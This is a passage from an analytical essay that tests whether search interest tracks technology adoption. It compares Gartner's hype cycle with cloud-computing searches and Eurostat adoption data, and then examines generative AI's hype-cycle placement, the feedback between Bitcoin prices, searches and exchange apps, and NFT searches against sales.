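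Products that are not yet on sale are the other promising case, since there are no past sales to beat. Schaer and colleagues studied this case despite their scepticism. *Estimating the market potential with pre-release buzz* (Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes, 2019), a working paper, combines searches made before release with the sales of a product's earlier generations to forecast sales over its whole life. *Predictive competitive intelligence with prerelease online search traffic* (Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes, 2022) treats the value of such searches for new-product forecasts as established and examines whether a company can use them to judge its competitors' launches. Pre-release searches help most with sequels and new models, because forecasters can use an earlier generation to estimate roughly how many sales a given amount of interest brings, which they can't do for the first product of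 its kind.

Tests on newer technologies that were already selling are discouraging. Schaer and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Jun and others of netbooks (small, cheap laptops) and Nintendo's Wii games console. Forecasts with search data did not beat the baseline for either product.

For most goods already on the market, past sales predict purchases better than searches do. Searches at best help estimate sales in the weeks before the next official figure. Nearly all these tests cover forecasts of between a day and a year ahead. A technology can take ten or twenty years to spread, and the main evidence on forecasts that long is the case in the previous section, where search data wrongly pointed to Facebook's collapse.

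## Cloud computing and the hype cycle

Companies that plan five or ten years ahead often rely on analysts' judgement instead of a forecasting model. The best-known example is the hype cycle, a chart that Gartner, an American research and advisory firm, has published since 1995. It shows expectations of a new technology peaking while hardly anybody uses it, slumping when it disappoints, and recovering as it matures. If expectations do follow this pattern, attention is misleading in a predictable way, and companies could allow for that.

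Cloud computing is a good case for testing the hype cycle because Gartner placed it on the chart year after year, Google has records of searches for the phrase, and Eurostat has figures from 2014 onwards on the firms that pay for it.

### The five phases

*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) is the firm's own explanation of its method. The chart plots a technology's visibility against its maturity, and every technology moves along the same curve through five phases. For most points on the curve, the paper also gives a rough share of intended users who have adopted the technology.

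| Phase | Attention | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release brings publicity | Usually nothing to buy yet, only prototypes |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Media speculate and small vendors multiply | Almost none |
| Trough of disillusionment | Failures make the news, then media interest wanes | Less than 5% |
| Slope of enlightenment | Interest rises again, this time along with use | From under 5% to about 30% |
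| Plateau of productivity | Interest levels off and later all but disappears | About 30%, and growing at its fastest |

The curve therefore predicts that attention will rise twice. Media speculation causes the first rise, which ends before many people have bought the technology, and growing use causes the second. Linden and Fenn expect that once a technology has millions of users, only a few specialist magazines will keep covering it.

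The Bass model also allows attention to fall while use rises. In the earlier example, though, searches peaked when 46% of eventual adopters had already adopted the technology, whereas in the hype cycle attention peaks when almost none have.

Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies conform to the curve because people are the constant. They also listed many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including AI, cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment. "Ghosts" work but never find enough buyers, and "embedded" technologies are absorbed into other products until nobody thinks of them as separate. A normal technology takes five to eight years to complete the cycle, a fast one two to four, and a slow one up to twenty. With so many exceptions, almost any history can be made to fit the scheme. The adoption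 figures in the table are the scheme's most testable part.

### Placement by consensus

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by what Linden and Fenn call a "consensus assessment" of its hype and maturity. They say that hype counts for more in the early phases and maturity for more in the later ones. The curve has the same shape for every technology and analysts choose only the position of each dot, so the chart cannot show interest in a technology rising steadily without a slump.

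One technology can also have several positions at once. In 2003, speech recognition was on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers. Both placements may well have been right. The meaning of a headline that a technology has "entered the trough" therefore depends on which chart and use the writer means.

In *Networking Trends*, a lecture at Washington University in St. Louis, Jain (2013) compared Gartner's chart by eye with Google Trends charts for several computing terms and thought the two seemed "highly correlated". Cloud computing was past its peak in both, big data (the analysis of very large data sets) was near its peak in both, and the internet of things was still climbing. Jain asked whether Gartner looked at Google Trends before publishing and thought it would be unwise not to. Even if Gartner's analysts didn't, they place young technologies largely by how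 much people are talking about them, so some agreement with search data is to be expected. That agreement doesn't show that either Gartner's chart or search data tracks how much a technology is used.

### Two records of cloud computing

Searches for "cloud computing" started from almost nothing in October 2007. A blog post from January 2010, *Interest in cloud computing up 3233* (2010), takes its title from the percentage rise to a high in November 2009. The chart that Shoaib and Das reproduce peaks later, in early 2011. Business Over Broadway's *Is Big Data The Most Hyped Technology Ever?*, a post based on another Google Trends chart, puts the peak about three and a half years after interest began to rise, which is spring 2011 if counted from October 2007. The two charts therefore agree to within a few months.

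Gartner's placements followed a similar course. According to Computer magazine, cloud computing was at the peak of inflated expectations in 2009. Pritchard's *Is 2011 the year of the cloud?* called it one of the most hyped technologies of 2010. It was still at the peak in 2011, though Knights's *Gartner says cloud hype reaching highest level yet* reported that private cloud, a cloud system used by a single company, had taken the highest position. A year later, McCallion's *Cloud computing users may be disillusioned says Gartner* reported that cloud computing had passed the peak and was heading towards the trough, while hybrid cloud, a mixture of private and public cloud, was just reaching the peak. By 2015 cloud computing was no longer on the chart.

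Eurostat measures adoption by surveying firms with at least ten staff. EUbusiness' *ICT usage in enterprises in 2014* (2014) reported the first results, in which 19% of firms across the 28 countries then in the EU used cloud services. The figure for 2014 is now 17.8%, presumably because it leaves out the United Kingdom, where an above-average share of firms used cloud services.

| Year | Gartner's placement | Searches for "cloud computing" | EU firms paying for cloud services |
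|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | At the peak | Rising, with a new high in November | – |
| 2011 | At the peak | Highest point, early in the year | – |
| 2012 | Moving into the trough | Past the peak | – |
| 2014 | – | Past the peak | 17.8% |
| 2015 | No longer on the chart | Past the peak | – |
| 2018 | – | – | 26% (28 countries) |
| 2023 | – | – | 45.3% |
| 2025 | – | – | 52.7% |

Gartner first put cloud computing at the peak of its hype cycle more than a year before searches peaked in 2011, but it kept it there until that year, so the two records match fairly well. Neither matches the timing of adoption, since about two-thirds of the 2025 level of adoption came after 2014, three years after searches peaked.

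Cloud adoption grew faster after 2018 than in the four years before. Computer Weekly reported that the 2018 figure of 26%, from a Eurostat survey of 158,000 companies, was seven percentage points higher than in 2014, a gain of under 2 points a year. The gain was nearly 4 points a year from 2018 to 2023 and 3.7 from 2023 to 2025. The 2018 figure still includes the United Kingdom, so the rise after 2018 was probably a little faster than this. If people had searched for the phrase mainly when their firms adopted cloud computing, searches would have peaked after 2018, not in 2011.

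Some countries' largest gains came very late. EUbusiness reports that between 2023 and 2025 the share rose by 19.7 percentage points in Lithuania, 14.2 in Italy and 13.7 in France. In Cyprus it fell from 52.9% to 51.4%, according to Cyprus Mail, but this may be only survey noise.

Spending on cloud computing has grown much faster than the number of firms using it. According to Amazon's annual reports, worldwide sales at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, rose 23-fold, from $4.6 billion in 2014 to $107.6 billion in 2024. The share of EU firms paying for cloud services only roughly tripled. Much of the growth in sales therefore came from existing customers moving more of their work to rented computers.

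### Gartner's thresholds against the EU figures

Linden and Fenn put adoption at under 5% in the trough and about 30% at the start of the plateau. In 2014, two years after Gartner showed cloud computing entering the trough, 17.8% of EU firms were paying for it. The EU as a whole reached the 30% level at some point between 2018 and 2023.

In 2011, Knights reported, Gartner forecast that cloud computing would reach the mainstream in less than five years. If the mainstream means 30% of firms, the forecast was at least two years too early for the EU. It was about right or even too late for Finland, where 65% of firms used cloud services in 2018, and far too early for Bulgaria, where the share was 8.3% that year and still 17.8% in 2025. Gartner may also have had larger companies in mind than the typical firm in Eurostat's sample. According to Eurostat, 85% of large businesses in the EU bought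 cloud services in 2025, compared with 52% of small and medium-sized ones.

Computer magazine took cloud computing's disappearance from Gartner's 2015 emerging technologies chart as a sign of mainstream adoption. That overstated adoption in Europe. A simpler explanation for many disappearances is that Gartner chooses only a few of the technologies it considers. For the 2024 chart, it picked 25 out of more than 2,000.

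Measured adoption also depends on what counts as cloud computing. Most EU firms that paid for cloud services in 2025 used them for email and office software. Only 28.2% of them, or about 15% of all EU firms, bought computing power to run their own software. Much of the excitement around 2010 was about renting servers, and by that narrower definition cloud adoption in Europe is still some way short of Gartner's 30%.

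### Why people stopped searching for the phrase

One explanation is that "cloud computing" became an ordinary phrase, and people who once looked it up moved on to more specific terms. A January 2016 blog post, *Cloud stats*, gives some support to this. Searches for "cloud computing" had dropped, which the post attributed to the cloud being widely understood, while searches for "IaaS" (infrastructure as a service, the renting of servers and storage) had stayed strong. Google divides both series by the same total, so growth in other searches cannot explain why one fell and the other held up. However, IaaS searches, which had followed use for a few years longer, also seemed to be levelling off by then, before adoption in the EU had really picked up speed.

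Searches for products might have followed use more closely still. A manager who wants email hosted elsewhere is likely to type the name of a product, such as Microsoft 365, and may never think of it as cloud computing. Most European buyers of cloud services use them for email, so this could account for a large part of the gap. But product names raise the same problem as Facebook did, because the index counts employees trying to reach their inbox along with managers deciding what to buy. Some searches for "Azure", Microsoft's cloud platform, may also be for the colour.

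The term was also becoming vague. Andy Burton, who chaired the Cloud Industry Forum, a British trade body, told McCallion in 2012 that its "liberal application" was diluting its meaning and confusing the market. Around this time, suppliers relabelled many existing services as cloud services. Buyers looking for a particular service would have had less and less reason to search for the general term.

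Attention may also move to the next subject whatever happens to use of the old one. In April 2013, Elliott expected searches for "big data" to overtake those for "cloud computing" within weeks (*Big Data Poised To Take Over From Cloud Computing (in Searches)*, 2013). Business Over Broadway noted that "cloud computing" had begun to rise just as "Web 2.0", an earlier buzzword for interactive websites, peaked, and that "big data" had begun to rise just as "cloud computing" peaked. The post suggests that a new technology takes over as the old one becomes commonplace, but cloud computing was not commonplace among European firms in 2011. It seems more likely that the same journalists, suppliers and IT workers had found something newer to talk about. Three terms chosen by one blogger are also too few to establish a general rule.

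The simplest and probably most important explanation is that people finish learning about a technology long before firms finish buying it. A systems manager needs to look up what cloud computing is only once, and may then wait years to buy it, until a server wears out or a contract ends. A firm that buys in 2019 may not need to look the phrase up, because its IT supplier already knows what it means. Jain's lecture summarises this as "Everyone who needs to know knows" on a slide about OpenFlow, a networking standard that had also passed its peak in searches.

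Jain's slides also show that in September 2013 the phrase "cloud computing" was far more prominent in Google searches in India than elsewhere. Google's country scores are relative, so most of the searches may still have come from other countries. Jain thought that India's interest in data-centre networks reflected the work its IT industry does for American companies, and the same could hold for cloud computing. If so, many of the people behind the worldwide index were training to supply the service or working for firms that did. They had no purchase of their own to make, and Eurostat's survey doesn't cover them.

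The learning explanation would also apply to other business technologies. *Searching for Meaning in Google's RFID Statistics* (RFID Journal, 2015) reported that searches for RFID, the radio tags that shops and warehouses use to track goods, peaked in 2005 and fell to about a fifth of that level over the next ten years. RFID Journal, a trade publication with an interest in the tags, did not find this surprising, because RFID was also at the peak of Gartner's chart in 2005.

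The first half of the hype cycle fits the search data for "cloud computing" well, because interest in the phrase peaked early and fell. The second half fits badly, because the curve shows attention rising again as adoption grows from 5% to 30%. EU adoption was passing through that range in the mid-2010s, but searches for the phrase were down in January 2016 and showed no sign of recovering.

### Systematic tests of the hype cycle

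One technology can't show whether the curve is typical, and Gartner's claim is general. On its website, Gartner presents the chart as a way to follow emerging technologies and predict their trajectory, and says a technology "inevitably" fails to meet early expectations. Three reviews have tested this claim against Gartner's archive.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence that technologies go through hype cycles, and found "incongruences" with Gartner's reports. They proposed that researchers still look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but within older life-cycle models such as the S-curve, and without Gartner's curve if necessary. The evidence is weak because Gartner's records contain its analysts' judgements, so an inconsistency may mean that a technology took an unusual path or that the analysts changed their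 minds about where it was in the cycle.

*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by the venture capitalist Michael Mullany, reviews the charts back to the first one, from 1995. Of the more than 200 technologies that had appeared on them, Mullany thought only a handful had moved through the cycle even somewhat predictably from start to finish, and cloud computing was one. The mismatches above are more telling because they come from one of the curve's best cases.

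Mullany's review depends on one experienced reader's judgment of which technologies succeeded. It is also limited by Gartner's choices about what to put on the chart. A technology that appears for one year and vanishes may have failed, but Gartner may also have renamed it, merged it with another or removed it to make room.

In 2024, The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended Mullany's work with data from Gartner and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread adoption. Many others spread without these swings, and some go from boom to bust and don't recover. Of the technologies that fall into the trough, it estimated that six in ten never rise again.

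If those two estimates are right, and four in ten technologies that enter the trough climb out and make up a fifth of the total, then about half of all technologies enter it. This assumes that climbing out means widespread adoption and that both figures refer to the same list. The other half never have a trough, or have not had one yet. A company that waits for the slump before buying would therefore wait in vain about half the time, and if the slump did come, the odds would be somewhat against a recovery.

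The figure of six in ten is probably too high, and the estimate of a fifth is likely too low, because some of the technologies had not had time to recover. Linden and Fenn allow up to two decades for the slow ones, and a technology that entered the trough in 2019 would have had only five years by the time of the count. Correcting the figures would still not make the full path the normal one, since the one-fifth would have to more than double for it to be even the most common outcome.

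All three tests rely on Gartner's placements, so they can show that the hype cycle is wrong by Gartner's own records, but not what a different observer would have recorded. A stronger test would choose technologies in advance and track their attention and adoption with data from outside Gartner, much as the table on cloud computing does for a single case.

### Generative AI after the peak

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, first appeared on Gartner's emerging technologies chart in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. APMdigest's *Gartner Emergent AI Will Have a Profound Impact on Business and Society* placed generative AI at the peak of inflated expectations in 2023. On 21 August 2024, Gartner (2024) announced that it was "over the Peak", as businesses turned from excitement about the underlying models to uses that earn a return. BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough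 of Disillusionment* (2024) reported the news the same day, under a headline that many readers would have taken as a forecast of decline.

In *Unveiling the Generative AI boom* (2026), Juan Pablo Mora-López, David Lopez-Lopez and Olga Rivera-Hernaez tested this placement by checking whether public indicators supported the picture of falling interest and investment. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, an article from Esade, the business school where Lopez-Lopez works, lists the five they used: venture capital investment, start-up creation, website traffic, Google searches and global media coverage.

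The study of generative AI found growth and no trough. Venture capital for generative AI kept rising while venture funding as a whole slowed. Web traffic dipped between May and September 2023, which the researchers suspect was due to university holidays in the United States, China and Europe, and rose again as companies released better models. Media coverage went up and down. The researchers also suggest that generative AI may skip some phases of the hype cycle, because companies offered it free to individuals instead of selling it first to corporate clients.

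The study is a fair challenge to Gartner's placement, but it has limits, and Mora-López and colleagues call it exploratory. Three of the five indicators (searches, media coverage and, to some extent, web traffic) measure attention. The other two measure the expectations of investors and founders, which are also high at the peak of the hype cycle. Growth in all five could therefore mean either that generative AI has escaped the trough or that it had not yet reached the peak. The indicators also don't capture disappointment. For example, a finance department could be disillusioned after a year-long pilot that produced nothing, yet still use ChatGPT every day.

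Gartner's 2025 charts nevertheless showed generative AI sliding into the trough, according to the Financial Times' *Generative AI's rapid journey through the 'hype cycle'*. JikGuard's *Gen AI disillusionment looms, according to Gartner's 2025 Hype Cycle report* puts it two to five years from the plateau. Gartner (2025) placed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, at the peak. Even as generative AI slid into the trough, the share of EU businesses using AI of any kind rose from 13% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat.

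In 2026 Gartner's separate chart for generative AI covered 30 technologies and placed none of them on the plateau. In *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), published in July, Gartner expected applications and assistants like ChatGPT to reach it soon. Hwang, a reporter for the Korean outlet Digital Today, relayed an account by The Register that applications such as coding assistants and tools that summarise text were climbing the slope, and that more than half of their target markets had adopted them. This is hard to reconcile with Linden and Fenn, who had the plateau beginning at about 30% adoption. Remaining worries about intellectual property and inaccurate output, which Hwang mentions, may have held the applications back. Gartner may also have changed its thresholds since 2003.

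AI agents fit the hype cycle just as poorly. Under the 2003 scheme, a technology one year past its peak should have almost no users, but in October Gartner (2026) reported that 17% of organisations had deployed agents and that more than 60% expected to within two years. Gartner also expected firms to cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

The hype cycle may fit generative AI poorly. Anna Brattström of the University of St Andrews and Hassan Hamadi of Lund University studied 200,000 posts on X from the five months after ChatGPT's launch. *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (University of St Andrews, 2026) reports that the hype did not follow the usual patterns and amounted to mass learning in real time. Five months is too short to reveal a trough, but the people posting could try the product immediately. In Gartner's scheme, excitement comes before there is a usable product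 to buy. Cloud computing, which European firms took more than a decade to adopt, was closer to that pattern.

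## Cryptocurrency and the price of Bitcoin

Bitcoin, the oldest and largest cryptocurrency, is digital money that no central bank issues. Anyone with a phone and a bank card can buy it on the day they first hear of it, whereas a firm takes longer to move to the cloud. Changes in Bitcoin's price prompt people both to search for it and to buy it, and their purchases can in turn move the price.

### How new buyers raise the price again

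Suppose the price of Bitcoin rises by 20% in a week. Newspapers report it, owners tell their friends, and people google "Bitcoin" out of curiosity. Some download the app of an exchange, a company that sells cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and buy a little.

The newcomers' purchases can raise the price further. The Bitcoin network releases new coins on a fixed schedule, up to a limit of 21 million, however many people want them, so new buyers have to offer existing owners more to make them sell. The higher price then brings more news, more searches and more buyers.

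How far the price climbs depends on how large each round of buying is relative to the one before. If a rise of 10% attracts buyers who add another 3%, that 3% attracts buyers who add 0.9%, and so on, the rises add up to 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14%. If each round were as large as the one before, the price would climb until nobody was left to buy. Attention is part of this loop, since people can't buy something they have never heard of, but it need not start the loop.

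### Prices and the use of exchange apps

Auer, Cornelli and colleagues (2022), in *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices*, tested whether buyers follow the price. Most of them work at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They used estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower of downloads and daily use of more than 200 crypto exchange apps in 95 countries from August 2015 to June 2022.

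In the period up to November 2021, the price of Bitcoin rose from $250 to $69,000 and the number of daily users rose from about 119,000 to 32.5 million. The correlation between the two was above 0.9, and the number of users lagged the price by about two months on average.

| Test | Bitcoin's price | Use of exchange apps |
|---|---|---|
| Level of use, by country and month | 1% higher | 0.9% to 1.1% more daily users |
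| Monthly changes in 57 countries | Up 15 percentage points | Users up 3 points at first, and still rising for seven months |
| China's crackdown, 2021 | Down 39% | Inflow of new users 30% smaller |
| Unrest in Kazakhstan, January 2022 | Down 19% | Inflow of new users 15% smaller |

The first row shows the largest effect but is the weakest evidence. The price and the number of daily users both grew roughly 275-fold, so comparing their levels was almost bound to show them rising one for one, just as sourdough searches matched bicycle sales. The second row compares changes instead, and the number of users at first rises only about a fifth as much as the price.

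The last two rows are the most useful for judging cause and effect, because something other than new users moved the price. In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on Bitcoin trading and mining, the computer work that processes payments and earns new coins. China had once hosted up to three-quarters of all mining. Many miners moved to Kazakhstan, where riots over fuel prices interrupted their work in January 2022. The price fell both times. Auer and colleagues compared daily app use in the 15 days before and after each event, leaving out the country where it happened.

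These episodes make it hard to argue that the price fell only because fewer people were joining. They don't fully isolate the effect of the price, though, because news of a ban could put people off by itself. Other things were also happening, such as Tesla ending Bitcoin payments for its cars in May 2021. The effect of the price may therefore be somewhat smaller than it appears in the table.

The same study also found an effect in the other direction. When the number of app users rose by 12 percentage points, the price rose by 6 points in the same month and 1.5 in the next. Combining this with the second row gives a rough size for the feedback. A 15-point price rise brings 3 points more users, who add just under 2 points to the price, about an eighth of the original rise. At that rate, a rise of 10% would grow to a little over 11%. The true figure could be higher, since users go on arriving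 for months. It could also be lower, because the main version of the model credits users with any movement that they and the price share within a month. (The paper's conclusion states that new users do not help predict the price, but its own text and statistical tables show that they do.)

Auer and colleagues also report that young men respond most to the price, which they take as a sign of speculation. Their coefficient for men under 35 is about three times the one for women over 35. But the coefficients measure changes in the number of users, not percentage changes, so larger groups tend to have larger coefficients. Men under 35 make up nearly 40% of app users and 41% of the sum of the four age and sex coefficients, so their coefficient may be larger only because there are more of them.

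### Why a download is a weak measure

A download shows that somebody was interested enough to install an app, but not that they bought anything. Total downloads also can't fall when people lose interest, a problem shared by surveys that ask whether people have "ever used" a technology. Sensor Tower counts one download per app store account, which removes repeated installations of the same app, but someone who tries three exchange apps still counts three times.

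People downloaded the apps in the study 565 million times between 2015 and mid-2022. Auer and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 220 million people owned cryptocurrency in June 2021. That estimate is a minimum and a year older, but much of the gap is probably due to people downloading more than one app. The app data also included about 700 million instances of monthly use in mid-2022, which is more than the total number of downloads, so these instances clearly do not each represent a separate person.

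Daily use is a better measure of adoption than downloads because it can fall. However, it includes owners who open the app only to check how much money they have made, which they probably do more often when the price is moving. Although the study describes its results as the entry of new users, most of its tests measure total daily use, which mixes adoption with intensity of use.

The well-known estimate that about three-quarters of users had lost money has the same weakness. It is based on 73% of users having downloaded their app when Bitcoin cost more than $20,000, which was above its price in October 2022. They lost money only if they bought Bitcoin around that time and kept it.

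### Searches and the price, in both directions

Later work on Bitcoin searches usually starts from *BitCoin meets Google Trends and Wikipedia*, which the economist Ladislav Kristoufek published in 2013. The study covered trading from mid-2011 to mid-2013. According to *Statistical Analysis of the Exchange Rate of Bitcoin*, it found a strong positive relationship between the price and searches, with each affecting the other.

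*What Are the Main Drivers of the Bitcoin Price?* (Kristoufek, 2015) returned to the question with data to February 2014 and a method that allows the relationship between searches and price to change over time. Until about the middle of 2012, the price led searches on both Google and Wikipedia. After that, neither clearly led, except in early 2013, when searches led the price as it rose from $13 to more than $200. When the price fell back, searches rose, and the price responded faster than it had on the way up. Because searches rose in both phases, search interest alone would not have distinguished them.

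Garcia, Tessone and colleagues (2014), in *The digital traces of bubbles*, estimated each step of the feedback loop separately. They used daily figures up to October 2013 for the price, Google searches for "bitcoin", tweets about Bitcoin, and downloads of the Bitcoin software, which they used to measure new users. They put the daily changes on a common scale and estimated how each depends on the previous day's changes.

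| A rise one day in | Changes the next day's | By |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Searches | +0.386 |
| Searches | New users | +0.158 |
| New users | Price | +0.137 |
| Searches | Tweets | +0.243 |
| Tweets | Price | +0.100 |
| Searches | Price | −0.233 |

The strongest link runs from the price to searches. Garcia and colleagues describe two loops that push the price up, one through new users and one through tweets, but both are weak. The loop through new users adds back less than 1% of the original price rise after three days (0.386 × 0.158 × 0.137), and the loop through tweets is about the same size. The direct link from searches to the price is negative and removes 9% of the rise after two days, so on these figures extra searches reduce a price rise in the short run.

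The negative link comes partly from crashes. Three of the four largest one-day falls in the price came the day after one of the eight largest jumps in searches. Garcia and colleagues think that people look up bad news, such as an attack on an exchange, before the price has fully reacted to it. If so, a spike in searches could warn of a fall and would be a poor sign of growing adoption. Both loops appeared only in the data from late November 2012 onwards, so they may not be permanent.

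The relationship was more one-sided on Twitter. *Nowcasting the Bitcoin Market with Twitter Signals* (Kaminski, 2014) found that heavy trading was followed within one to three days by more tweets expressing hope, fear or worry, but that tweets did not help predict the market. Kaminski warned that a common cause can produce a lag like this. For example, if news of a price rise reached traders within minutes and everyone else the next day, trading could increase before emotional tweets did without causing them.

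A later study, *The link between Bitcoin and Google Trends attention* (Aslanidis, Bariviera and López, 2021), built a search index by averaging the daily Google Trends scores of up to 38 terms. Using just five terms, including "Bitcoin", "BTC" and "blockchain", gave similar results. Averaging gives every term equal weight, so "BTC" counts for as much as "Bitcoin" even if far fewer people search for it.

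Aslanidis and colleagues tested the direction of influence with transfer entropy, which serves the same purpose as the Granger test but does not assume a straight-line relationship. Searches and Bitcoin's returns (its daily percentage gains and losses) each carried information about the other for up to six days. Large price swings in either direction carried more information about later searches than searches did about later swings. They found no link between January 2015 and July 2016, when few people had heard of Bitcoin.

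Searches seem to respond more to activity in the market than to whether the price is going up. *Social media and bitcoin metrics* compared daily percentage changes from January 2017 to December 2018. Google searches had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of bitcoins changing hands that day, but their correlation with the change in price was −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

None of this work shows that searches can forecast Bitcoin's price or the number of its owners. Kristoufek (2015) and Aslanidis and colleagues did not test their results on data from other periods. Garcia and colleagues checked their model against the months they had used to fit it. It reproduced the price well (a correlation of 0.84) but the number of new users poorly (0.23).

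Garcia and Schweitzer (2015), in *Social signals and algorithmic trading of Bitcoin*, chose their signals from data up to January 2014 and then simulated trading on later prices. The simulated trades were very profitable, but they were based on trading volume and the tone and polarisation of tweets. Garcia and Schweitzer had already excluded searches because a jump in searches changed later returns by less than 0.1%.

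### Owners and payers

Surveys are a better check on adoption than apps because they ask people what they did. The Federal Reserve's *Banking* (2026), part of its yearly report on household finances, gives the share of American adults who used cryptocurrency in each of the past five years.

| Use in the past year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 12% | 10% | 7% | 8% | 10% |
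| Bought it or held it as an investment | 11% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Paid for something with it | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Sent it to friends or family | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The survey is online, so it may slightly overstate the use of new technologies. The share investing fell by more than a third between 2021 and 2023 and then partly recovered, while the share making payments stayed at 1% or 2% throughout. Bitcoin's inventor described it as electronic cash, and its adoption for that purpose in the United States has barely changed in five years. In a separate 2024 survey that the Federal Reserve cites, 0.3% of adults had paid with cryptocurrency in the past month, while 83% had paid with cash.

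Over part of the same period, the share of people in the euro area who owned cryptocurrency rose from 4% to 9%, Il Sole 24 Ore reported, citing the European Central Bank's two latest payment surveys, from 2022 and 2024. Rates ranged from 6% in Germany to 15% in Slovenia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Cryptocurrencies growing more popular in eurozone, says ECB* (2024). Here too, most owners held cryptocurrency as an investment. In the Netherlands 90% used it only for that purpose, and in Germany 82%.

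Between 2022 and 2024, cryptocurrency use in the United States fell from 10% to 8% while ownership in the euro area more than doubled, so no worldwide search index could match both trends. The Federal Reserve and the ECB ask different questions, but that can hardly explain opposite trends. Search interest matched the longer trend in the United States a little better, since both the peak in searches and the share of users were lower in 2024 than in 2021. The match was much worse worldwide. The estimated number of owners rose from 5 million in 2016 to over 220 million in 2021, yet searches peaked lower in 2021 than in 2017.

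### The price records of 2024 and 2025

*Regularity in Cryptocurrency Market Cycles* compares attention with the market in each cycle, the period from one "halving" to the next. Roughly every four years, a halving cuts in half the number of new coins that miners receive. The table gives each cycle's highest Google Trends score and the highest total value of all cryptocurrencies. Data for the current cycle run to July 2026.

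| Cycle | Peak in Google searches for Bitcoin | Score | Peak in market value | Market value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | 9 December 2017 | 62 | 7 January 2018 | $0.69 trillion | 29 days |
| 2020–2024 | 20 May 2021 | 48 | 8 November 2021 | $2.90 trillion | 172 days |
| 2024 onwards | 11 November 2024 | 39 | 6 October 2025 | $4.22 trillion | 329 days |

The market was worth six times as much at its latest peak as in January 2018, even though searches reached a lower peak each time. When Bitcoin passed its old price record in March 2024, searches stayed below their May 2021 level. They jumped that November, when the price set new records after Donald Trump, who had courted cryptocurrency investors, won the US presidential election. The price passed $100,000 in December and set a higher record in October 2025, but neither Google searches nor Wikipedia views returned to their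 late-2024 peaks that year.

The gaps of 29, 172 and 329 days vary too much to show when to expect a market peak, although their widening could be read as a sign that attention now peaks nearly a year before the market. An investor can also recognise a peak in searches only after it has passed. Someone who sold when Wikipedia views peaked in December 2024, with Bitcoin just under $100,000, would have missed a further rise of about a quarter. They would still have been better off than someone who held until 26 August 2026, when the price was $78,729, according to IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin's Best August Since 2017 Remains 38% Below October Record* (2026).

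Weekly changes in searches for Bitcoin had a correlation of 0.18 with the previous week's change in market value and only 0.07 with the next week's. The paper did not aim to forecast prices and did not test unseen periods. People also search when prices fall. In the paper's unsmoothed daily data, searches briefly rose above their November 2024 peak on 6 February 2026, during a sharp drop in price.

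Searches may be weaker partly because investors no longer have to look for an exchange. In January 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, approved exchange-traded funds that hold Bitcoin. Savers and large investors can buy shares in these funds through an existing brokerage account, without opening a new account or installing an app. A pension fund that invests $100 million may produce no Google searches, whereas 100,000 people investing $1,000 each might produce several hundred thousand.

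The funds can't be the whole explanation, because the peak in searches fell by almost a quarter between 2017 and 2021, before these American funds existed. The peak of November 2024 came ten months after they began trading. People who own a fund may still google the price of Bitcoin. *Regularity in Cryptocurrency Market Cycles* lists institutional investors among the possible causes, along with exchange apps, social media, AI assistants and the public's greater familiarity with cryptocurrency, but does not test any of them. A first test would be to compare searches in countries where savers could buy such funds with searches in countries where they couldn't.

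If the funds replace some purchases on exchanges, app data will miss those investors as well. Surveys may also miss some of them, because the Federal Reserve asks whether people bought or held cryptocurrency, and someone with a Bitcoin fund in a retirement account might reasonably answer no.

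## Web3 and NFTs

App data and surveys probably miss some Bitcoin investors, while figures on NFT use are too high because they include nonexistent customers and sales that traders made to themselves.

Web3 is the idea of an internet that runs on blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. People would use tokens to pay for things and to prove what they own. According to The Information, the term became shorthand for almost everything connected with crypto. An NFT is a token that records who owns one particular item, usually a digital picture, though other people can still save copies of the picture. White, Wilkoff and Yildiz (2022), in *The role of the media in speculative markets*, contrast NFTs with dollars, which are interchangeable. A $20 bill is worth two $10 bills, but no NFT can replace another.

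### Searches and sales

White and colleagues counted $5.3 million of NFT trades in 2019 and $12 billion in 2021 on five marketplaces. OpenSea, the largest, handled about 96% of the money.

The table compares searches with sales around the peak. Most of the figures are from CoinGape. The May figures are from BeInCrypto, which looked up "non-fungible token" instead of "NFT" and took its sales figures from a different tracker.

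| Month | Searches (peak = 100) | Sales (January 2022 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 52 | 57 |
| January 2022 | 100 | 100 |
| May 2022 | 26 | 24 |
| December 2022 | 16 | 12 |

Searches peaked in the week of 16 to 22 January 2022, the same month as sales, and both then fell at roughly the same rate. Monthly sales figures can't show whether searches moved a week or two before sales did. Sales never recovered. EconoTimes' *NFT Sales Rise to $35.11 Million as Transactions Decline* (2026) gives a weekly total equivalent to about $150 million a month, or 3% of the January 2022 figure.

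Searches also tracked trading closely as the market rose. The Block's *Google search volume for NFT marketplace OpenSea reached an all-time high* (2021) reported that the search score for "OpenSea" rose from 73 to 100 in one week of August 2021, when trading on the site had already nearly tripled that month. Many of the people searching were probably trying to reach the site.

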